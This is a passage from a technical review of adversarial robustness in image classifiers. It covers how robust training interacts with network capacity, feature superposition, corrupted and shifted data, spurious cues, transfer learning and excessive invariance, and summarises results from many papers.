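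The assumption about the data matters too. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a general distribution. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work that extends the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common ones for classification.

### Robust training and narrow networks

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, looked for signs of a capacity shortage inside trained networks. They recorded the activations of every layer on the same images and compared the layers in pairs. Their measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

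$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per image and one column per unit. Each column is centered to have mean zero. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

In standard networks, the layers formed blocks, and layers within a block were similar to one another but not to layers outside it. In robust networks, the blocks largely disappeared, and even distant layers were similar. Cianfarani and colleagues then varied the network's width and the perturbation budget used in training on CIFAR-10. The blocks faded both when they raised the budget from 2/255 to 16/255 and when they narrowed the network. They conclude that a larger budget makes the task harder and so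 lowers the network's capacity relative to the task.

At the larger budgets, width made little difference, and widening a robust network by an order of magnitude didn't bring the blocks back. If too little capacity alone explained the missing blocks, we would expect a much wider network to recover at least some of them. One of the robust networks also correctly classified 98.2% of its attacked training images but only 44.2% of attacked test images, so it struggled to generalise, as Yang and colleagues' network did.

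### More features than dimensions

Counting dimensions gives only a rough idea of how many features a layer can store, because features can share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this sharing, known as superposition, in a network small enough to analyse completely. The network compresses n input numbers into m < n dimensions and then tries to reproduce them:

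$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each input number is a feature, and the matching column of W is the direction that stores it. There are no labels, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, so every feature is worth storing if there is room.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they are nonzero. If they are always nonzero, the network stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is zero 90% of the time, it stores all five in a pentagon.

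Storing an extra feature lowers the loss, but features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, so activating one makes others seem slightly active. When features are rarely active, interference is also rare, and the ReLU and a negative bias b can remove most of what remains. Extra features therefore cause little interference on ordinary data.

An adversary can make the interference add up. Before the ReLU, the network's output for the first feature in the pentagon is a weighted sum of all five inputs, with weights of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. An ℓ2 attack of size ε that follows these weights changes the output by 1.58ε, compared with at most ε if the feature had its own dimension. The squared error is therefore 2.5 times as large, which matches the ratio of five features to two dimensions. In general, when n features of equal length are spread evenly over m dimensions,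 the squared error grows by a factor of n/m.

Elhage and colleagues found much the same in their trained networks. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required training on attacks as large as 80% of the input's norm.

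### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied this effect in more detail in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a toy network with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained it on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, with each attack limited to a tenth of the input's norm. They counted the stored features by summing the squared weights in W, since a fully stored feature contributes about 1 and a dropped one contributes 0.

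At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and made the network less vulnerable. In the pair of networks examined most closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard network. Yet adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

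Gorton and Lewis argue that if robustness requires less superposition, it reduces a network's capacity, which would help explain why robust networks are less accurate. On this view, the standard network wastes no capacity. It uses superposition to store extra features with little loss of performance on ordinary data, and robust training limits its ability to do so.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real networks is indirect, because nobody knows the full list of features in them. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active units, on ImageNet networks trained with different ℓ2 budgets. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of fewer features and less interference, and say they can think of no other explanation. But an autoencoder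 would also do better if a robust network's activations varied in fewer directions, whether or not its features overlapped.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and found a more complicated pattern. They computed the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each autoencoder unit, and from it an effective number of features:

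$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

If 50 units are equally active, F is 50. Units that are rarely or weakly active add little, so F might still be near 50 even if a thousand units are active at some point.

Adversarial training raised F on tasks with two classes, to as much as twice its original value, but often lowered it on tasks with ten classes, by up to 60%. However, single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network drops features when capacity is scarce and adds "defensive features" when it is abundant.

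These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis. Fitting 100 features into 20 dimensions makes capacity scarce by design, and a thousand ImageNet classes may also make it scarce in a network of ordinary size. Bereska and colleagues studied easier datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To test this explanation, researchers would have to apply the same measure to the same network design on both easy and hard tasks.

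The network may use the added features to suppress fragile ones, but F can't distinguish features that defend against attacks from robust features that replaced fragile ones. To tell them apart, Bereska and colleagues suggest training one autoencoder on both a standard and a robust network. They also warn that F depends on the autoencoder's settings and is better for comparing networks than for counting features.

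Widening a layer does not always make a network more robust. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to name the largest of several classes of input. When the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks closely followed the pattern of interference between features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that giving the layer as many dimensions as classes made the feature directions perpendicular, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. But in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was low and roughly constant whether the last layer was narrow or wide.

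Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. Shi and colleagues weigh the conflicting results on adversarial training and say it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

### Seventy features dropped out of a hundred

None of these experiments separates fragile features from robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Adam Elimadi, does so in the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 randomly chosen features robust by multiplying them by 6.0 and made the other 70 fragile by multiplying them by 0.2. The attack budget was again a tenth of the average input norm.

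The adversarially trained network dropped all 70 fragile features and kept all 30 robust ones at each of the four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90. The standard network dropped no features at 0.88 and 0.90. The sum of squared weights was lower after adversarial training, so the network did not use the freed capacity to store the remaining features more strongly.

This is the clearest available example of robust training dropping fragile features and nothing else, but the result depends largely on the sizes of the features and the budget. These sizes can be estimated from Elimadi's published code, which sets a feature to zero unless its random value exceeds the sparsity level. At a sparsity level of 0.90, an active feature therefore lies between 0.90 and 1 before scaling. The table gives typical sizes in the ℓ2 norm.

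| | Sparsity 0.78 | Sparsity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| One active fragile feature | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| All active fragile features together | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| One active robust feature | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The attack budget is five to eight times the size of one fragile feature and about twice the size of all the active ones combined. An adversary could therefore erase every fragile feature in an input, but could remove at most about a quarter of one robust feature. The fragile features also make up only 0.26% of the total squared signal. Dropping them loses the network almost nothing and reduces the number of features per dimension that an attack can exploit from 5 to 1.5.

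A harder test would give the features a range of sizes, some just above the budget and some just below. If training dropped features according to their fragility, the cut-off should move with the budget. The test should also make the fragile features matter more for the loss, as they do in photographs, where they can raise accuracy by several points.

The contrast with the standard network is also smaller than it looks. Elimadi counts a feature as stored if the length of its direction is at least 0.01. When the network reads a feature back, it multiplies the feature's value by the square of this length, so a feature at the threshold returns at one ten-thousandth of its original value. The standard network may have stored some of the 70 features too weakly to be useful.

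The robust network also had little to fill the freed capacity with, because the data contained only 100 features and it had already stored all 30 robust ones. Photographs contain far more potential features than any network stores, so a network that drops fragile features from photographs might learn robust ones it previously had no room for, which this experiment could not show.

In Elimadi's earlier experiment, all 100 features had the same scale, and adversarial training again made the network drop more of them than standard training did. By the same kind of estimate, the budget was only 0.3 to 0.4, less than half the size of one active feature, so the adversary could not have erased any feature. Since the features were all alike, the network can't have dropped some for being more fragile than others. It probably dropped them to reduce interference among the rest. Robust training can thus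 remove features that would survive an attack on their own, because too many features share too few dimensions.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the kept ones. This evidence is weak because the analysis rescales every feature's direction to the same length before comparing them. A dropped feature's direction has a length below 0.01 before rescaling, so the rescaled direction may mostly reflect arbitrary small values left over from training.

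### Do hidden layers still contain fragile features?

A robust network could compute fragile features and then ignore them. The small network in Li and Li's theory does something similar, since its filters still respond weakly to the fragile pattern after adversarial training.

The layer-by-layer feature counts of Bereska and colleagues suggest that deeper networks don't waste capacity in this way. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the effective number of features by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. If the early layers still computed fragile features that later layers discarded, we might expect the number to fall in the deep layers instead. But the counts don't separate fragile features from robust ones, so the early layers could have lost robust features and kept fragile ones.

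Using CKA, Cianfarani and colleagues found that a robust network's layers respond to attacked images almost exactly as they do to the originals. The layers could still contain fragile features, because CKA is poor at detecting them. Suppose a layer has ten directions with equal variance and an eleventh, fragile direction with a hundredth of that variance. Deleting the eleventh gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.999995. A fragile feature could therefore disappear, or reverse under attack, without visibly changing the score. In standard networks, too, CKA showed similar responses to attacked and original images in up to the first third of the layers, even though the attacks changed the final answer.

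Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, found hidden layers that do move under attack. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images, 45 of them each against one of three single-step attacks, and mapped the last hidden layer into three dimensions. The group trained against what they call an ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy under its own attack, but its hidden layer moved more across the three attacks than that of any other adversarially trained group. At the largest attack budget, only 30% of attacked images still had their original among their ten nearest neighbours.

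This could mean that the hidden layer contains fragile directions that the output ignores. A simpler explanation is that the attacks differed in strength. The study's ℓ∞ attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full budget and all the others by less, whereas the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full budget. With the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 23 points of accuracy under FGSM and less than 6 under the study's attack. The group that seemed the most robust had trained against this weaker attack, and FGSM lowered its accuracy by 72 points at the largest budget. Movement in a hidden layer also doesn't show that the directions it moves in predict the label.

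The fixed-target images from Ilyas and colleagues would allow a more direct test, because the labels match only the fragile features. Researchers could freeze a robust network and use these images to train a linear classifier, or probe, on one of its hidden layers. If the probe then classified ordinary photographs better than chance, that layer would still contain predictive fragile features.

A successful probe would show that the features are present, but not that the network uses much capacity on them. As Shi and colleagues point out, many properties of an input are easy to read even from a network with random weights. Researchers would therefore need to compare the result with an untrained network, then delete the fragile direction from the layer and see whether the trained network's answers change. If nothing changed, the network was carrying the feature without using it. If standard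 accuracy fell, the network was still relying on it. If only robust accuracy fell, the network was probably using that direction to cancel the effect of attacks, in which case the capacity was not wasted.

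## Does dropping fragile features help or hurt on other data and other tasks?

A feature is predictive only for a particular task and kind of data. If either changes, a feature that used to raise accuracy can become useless or misleading, and a network that ignores it may be more accurate than one that relies on it.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, dropping the weak features can hurt or help. On the original data, the sign of the average of the 10,000 weak features gives the correct class 99.9% of the time, while x₁ is right 95% of the time. Suppose a new camera, rather than an adversary, raises every feature by 0.03, whatever the class. The average now has a mean of 0.06 in class +1 and zero in class −1, so its sign is right only 75% of the time. x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

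Suppose instead that x₁ describes the background of a photograph, and that the background is unrelated to the class in the new photographs. A classifier that uses only x₁ is then right half the time, while the weak features predict the class as well as before. Dropping fragile features therefore helps if they become less predictive on the new data, and hurts if the robust features do.

### Corrupted medical images

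The medical images that Mouton and colleagues studied mostly behave like the first case. They used five sets of small images: colon tissue (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST) and CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST). For each set they trained three networks of the same design:

- a standard network, free to use all features
- a network that relied mainly on robust features, trained with TRADES at β = 5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255
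- a network that had mainly fragile features to learn from, trained on adversarial images relabelled with random target classes

The networks were tested on ordinary images and on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images after changes such as noise, blur, altered contrast and JPEG compression. Performance was measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class doesn't dominate the result.

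| Dataset | Ordinary images: standard | Ordinary images: robust | Corrupted images: standard | Corrupted images: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the four classes of OctMNIST, so the standard network was close to chance on the corrupted images. By these figures, the robust network would be more accurate overall if more than about 37% of the tissue images, or 24% of the retinal scans, were corrupted.

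Across the five sets, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. On most sets, it raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the robust network was not the most accurate on corrupted X-rays and the network trained on fragile features remained accurate. On ordinary X-rays, that network scored 81.62%, compared with 83.68% for the robust one. On the other four sets, corruption reduced its accuracy to slightly above chance. A feature that an adversary can reverse may thus survive blur and noise, because these, unlike an adversary's changes, are not chosen to do the most damage.

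Under AutoAttack, the robust networks kept balanced accuracies of 57% to 74%, while the other networks fell to almost zero. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 slightly lowered the robust networks' accuracy on ordinary images but did not change the overall pattern.

Mouton and colleagues point out that their corruptions are artificial, so the result might not hold for images from another hospital. They also did not train any network on corrupted images, and doing so could narrow the gap. All the networks were convolutional and classified two-dimensional images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

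### Noise, blur and fog

The gain on corrupted images might come from dropping fragile features, or simply from training on perturbed images. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested three CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of corruptions: an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained on images with random noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. They averaged the results over five levels of severity.

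| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |

Training with random noise did as well overall on corrupted images as adversarial training. Higher accuracy on these images is therefore weak evidence that a network has dropped its fragile features. However, noise training also makes a network somewhat more robust to attacks and may remove a few fragile features.

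Ford and colleagues explain the link between noise and attacks with geometry. If a linear classifier makes errors at a rate μ when an image receives noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, this distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, more than twenty times as far, because most of the noise points in directions that don't matter. To double the distance to the nearest error, the classifier must tolerate twice as much noise at the same error rate. Ford and colleagues measured both quantities in neural networks and found them close to this line, so a network that resists small attacks should usually resist large random noise as well.

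Adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images. In the heaviest fog, accuracy was 76.6% for the standard network and 44.2% for the robust one. At the lowest contrast, it was 85.7% and 55.3%. Ford and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible cause is that fog shrinks the differences between pixels. If it reduces an edge of 40 brightness steps to 6, the edge is smaller than the changes of up to 8 steps that the robust network learned to ignore.

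On MNIST, adversarial training reduced accuracy on noisy images. Under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, the standard network classified 96.9% of digits correctly and the robust network 78.2%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the robust network rounding pixels towards black or white, a strategy overfitted to the kind of perturbation used in training.

### Robust cues that mislead

A robust feature can be spurious, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The green background behind many frogs is an example. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features.

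Their theory concerns linear regression, where the model predicts a number with weights θ. For Gaussian data, they show that the adversarial loss equals

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2.$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error on unmodified data, and ‖θ‖_q is how far an attack can move the prediction per unit of budget. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values. Among models that make the same predictions, the loss is therefore lower for those with a smaller ‖θ‖_q.

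Suppose the correct answer equals a core feature, such as the object's shape, and a background feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A model can predict perfectly with a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can move the prediction by ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, because the attack must split its budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours using the background. If the background feature later equals the negative of the core feature, the two contributions cancel and the model predicts zero for every input.

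An ℓ∞ attack shifts the output of both versions by ε, so the background offers no advantage. But if the background feature varies three times as much as the core feature, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the same predictions, and the attack shifts the output by only ε/3. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had a larger scale than the core features.

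They then tested 20 robust ImageNet networks, trained with five budgets in each norm, against standard networks of the same two designs. One test pastes objects onto new backgrounds, from either the same class or a random one, and measures how much lower accuracy is with the random-class backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than their standard counterparts. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

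The Waterbirds dataset gave similar results. It combines pictures of land and water birds with land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training images. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the background did not match the bird.

The robust networks kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as the standard ones on corrupted ImageNet images, whose backgrounds still match their objects, but a smaller share on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this difference to spurious cues. But ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation as well as the background, and the robust networks were less accurate to begin with. A comparison with equally inaccurate standard networks would show whether less accurate networks in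 general rely more on backgrounds. The test with pasted backgrounds is better evidence because it isolates the cue, and in that test the effect grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

A spurious cue can improve robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that the tint indicated which half of the classes each belonged to. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. We therefore can't tell from robust accuracy on familiar data whether a network is using the object or its surroundings.

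*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyzes a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with some probability. If that probability is moderate, small ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature. They can still do so when the spurious correlation is very strong, if the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separates them more clearly and the correlation is strong, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations can increase reliance on it. The paper's experiments match this analysis, but they use linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Nobody yet has a good way to measure how clearly the features of real photographs separate the classes.

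### Reusing a network for a new task

In transfer learning, a network trained on a large dataset is the starting point for another task. The simplest method freezes the network and fits a linear classifier to the outputs of its penultimate layer. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights, which takes more compute.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, compared a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially on ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 3. They retrained only the last linear layer and the normalisation step before it.

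| New task | Robust network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Flowers | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| Cars | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Birds | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

The robust network did better than the standard one on images unlike those in ImageNet and worse on similar ones. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, and telling breeds apart is part of the original task, so the standard network's fine-grained features were well suited to the new classifier.

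Salman and colleagues got better results with robust networks. With frozen features, the best robust network matched or beat the best standard one on all 12 of their tasks, including cars (51.4% against 44.5%) and a set of bird species (50.8% against 48.4%). The main difference is probably the budget. Terzi and colleagues used a budget of 3 throughout, while Salman and colleagues chose the best one for each task, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the others.

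Salman and colleagues suggest that tasks with finer distinctions need smaller budgets. If a single pixel determines the class and differs between classes by less than the budget, a robust network may have learned to ignore that difference. To test this, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again, which removes fine detail. The best budgets for all the tasks then resembled those for the CIFAR datasets. This supports the explanation, although they call resolution a crude measure of how fine a distinction is.

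Full fine-tuning removes most of the difference between robust and standard networks, so what a network discarded on its first task matters much less if all its layers are retrained. In Salman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the robust network led by 14 points with frozen features but by only one point after full fine-tuning, 98.7% against 97.7%. Terzi and colleagues found the same pattern with networks first trained on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the robust network led by 15 points when only the last layers were retrained, and the two networks were level at 96.6% after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's lead fell from almost six points to less than half a point.

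Robustness can also carry over to other tasks. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, in a simple theoretical model, that if adversarial training leaves each hidden unit responding to a single feature, a classifier later fitted to those units without any attacks is robust too. In practice the benefit varies. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that on Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, training a linear classifier on a frozen robust network gave at least 20 points more robustness than other kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, at similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same method had no clear advantage in robustness and was less accurate.

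Robust training on a narrow dataset can make a general-purpose network worse on other data. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses one version of CLIP as a teacher to make another version robust. When the teacher had first been adversarially trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the student improved on Tiny-ImageNet but became much worse on several other datasets.

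### Less information, but images that can be rebuilt

Terzi and colleagues connect better transfer to a loss of information, which seems contradictory. Their measure is the Fisher information that a representation z holds about the input x. It describes how much the distribution of z changes when x changes slightly. For a small ℓ2 budget ε, they show that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\,|\,x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1,$$

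where λ₁ is the sensitivity of z in its most sensitive direction. Adversarial training keeps the left side small and so reduces λ₁. Random noise of the same size would penalise only the average sensitivity over all directions. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 directions, one very sensitive direction hardly affects that average.

Ilyas and colleagues used a search to rebuild images from a network's representation of them. When the search starts from random noise, it works better with a robust network's representation than with a standard one's. If the robust network had discarded everything except the class, the search could at best produce a typical image of that class.

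Low sensitivity alone doesn't destroy information. Suppose a representation is one pixel's value multiplied by 0.001. It hardly responds to changes in the pixel, so its Fisher information is low, but anyone who knows the representation exactly can divide by 0.001 and recover the pixel. If the representation also contains noise of size 0.01, the recovered value is off by about 10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the information is lost in practice.

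Terzi and colleagues define effective information as the information that survives when noise like that of the training process disturbs the network's weights. Adversarial training lowers this quantity, but the undisturbed network still keeps details that its own classifier hardly uses, and a new linear classifier may be able to use some of them. A standard network also keeps plenty of information, but a search that starts from a noise image can match another image's features by adding faint, fragile patterns. Such patterns have little effect on a robust network, so the search has to reproduce the visible content.

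This explains the rebuilt images better than it explains the transfer results. The theory does not predict which details a linear classifier can use, and Terzi and colleagues offer it as an intuition.

### Ignoring changes that alter the class

So far, the discarded features have been useful for some data and dispensable for others. Training for robustness can also make a network discard the feature that defines the class. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. An allowed change alters an image's true class, but the network keeps its old answer, which still counts towards robust accuracy.

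Besides altering digits by hand, the researchers built an automatic method. It finds a training digit of another class that closely resembles the original after small shifts and rotations, then moves the original towards it within an ℓ∞ budget. With a budget of 0.4, 37 of 100 altered digits convinced people that they showed a different digit. The network with the mathematical guarantee matched the original labels on 96% of the 100 images, but matched people's labels on only 63%. With a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the successful alterations, and a network trained adversarially at that budget agreed on none. These percentages come from few images, but agreement with people fell steadily as the training budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

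Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits, and Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a variant of Tsipras and colleagues' model. The true class depends only on x₁, which is 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. A second feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, x₂ matches the true class barely more than half the time. But the people who compile a dataset leave out unusual cases, so x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time in the cleaned data.

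An adversary with a budget of 0.6 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not x₂. The robust objective therefore favours a classifier that ignores x₁ and uses x₂. This classifier has about 95% accuracy on the cleaned data, with or without an attack, but is little better than guessing on the full range of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels plays the role of x₂ in MNIST. This count predicts an 8 well in that dataset and withstands a budget of 0.4, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting pixels.

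This is the clearest case of a robustness objective discarding information that the task needs, and testing doesn't expose the loss because the test images went through the same cleaning. It happens because the perturbation budget is larger than the smallest change that alters an image's class. A smaller budget avoids this failure but may leave the network sensitive to larger changes that people would ignore. No single pixel distance separates the changes that alter the class from the ones people would ignore. For example, in two ImageNet photographs, random noise with the same ℓ2 size as a replacement of the main object made no visible difference to what the pictures showed.

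For colour photographs, the usual budgets are mostly too small to change how people classify an image. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But 8/255 is sometimes enough, as with the horse image altered by Bartoldson and colleagues. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that robust ImageNet networks can also group images differently from people at the usual 4/255.

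Tramèr and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding small rotations and shifts to the attacks used in training, since neither changes a digit's class. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but at large perturbation budgets they still agreed less often than a network with no defence.
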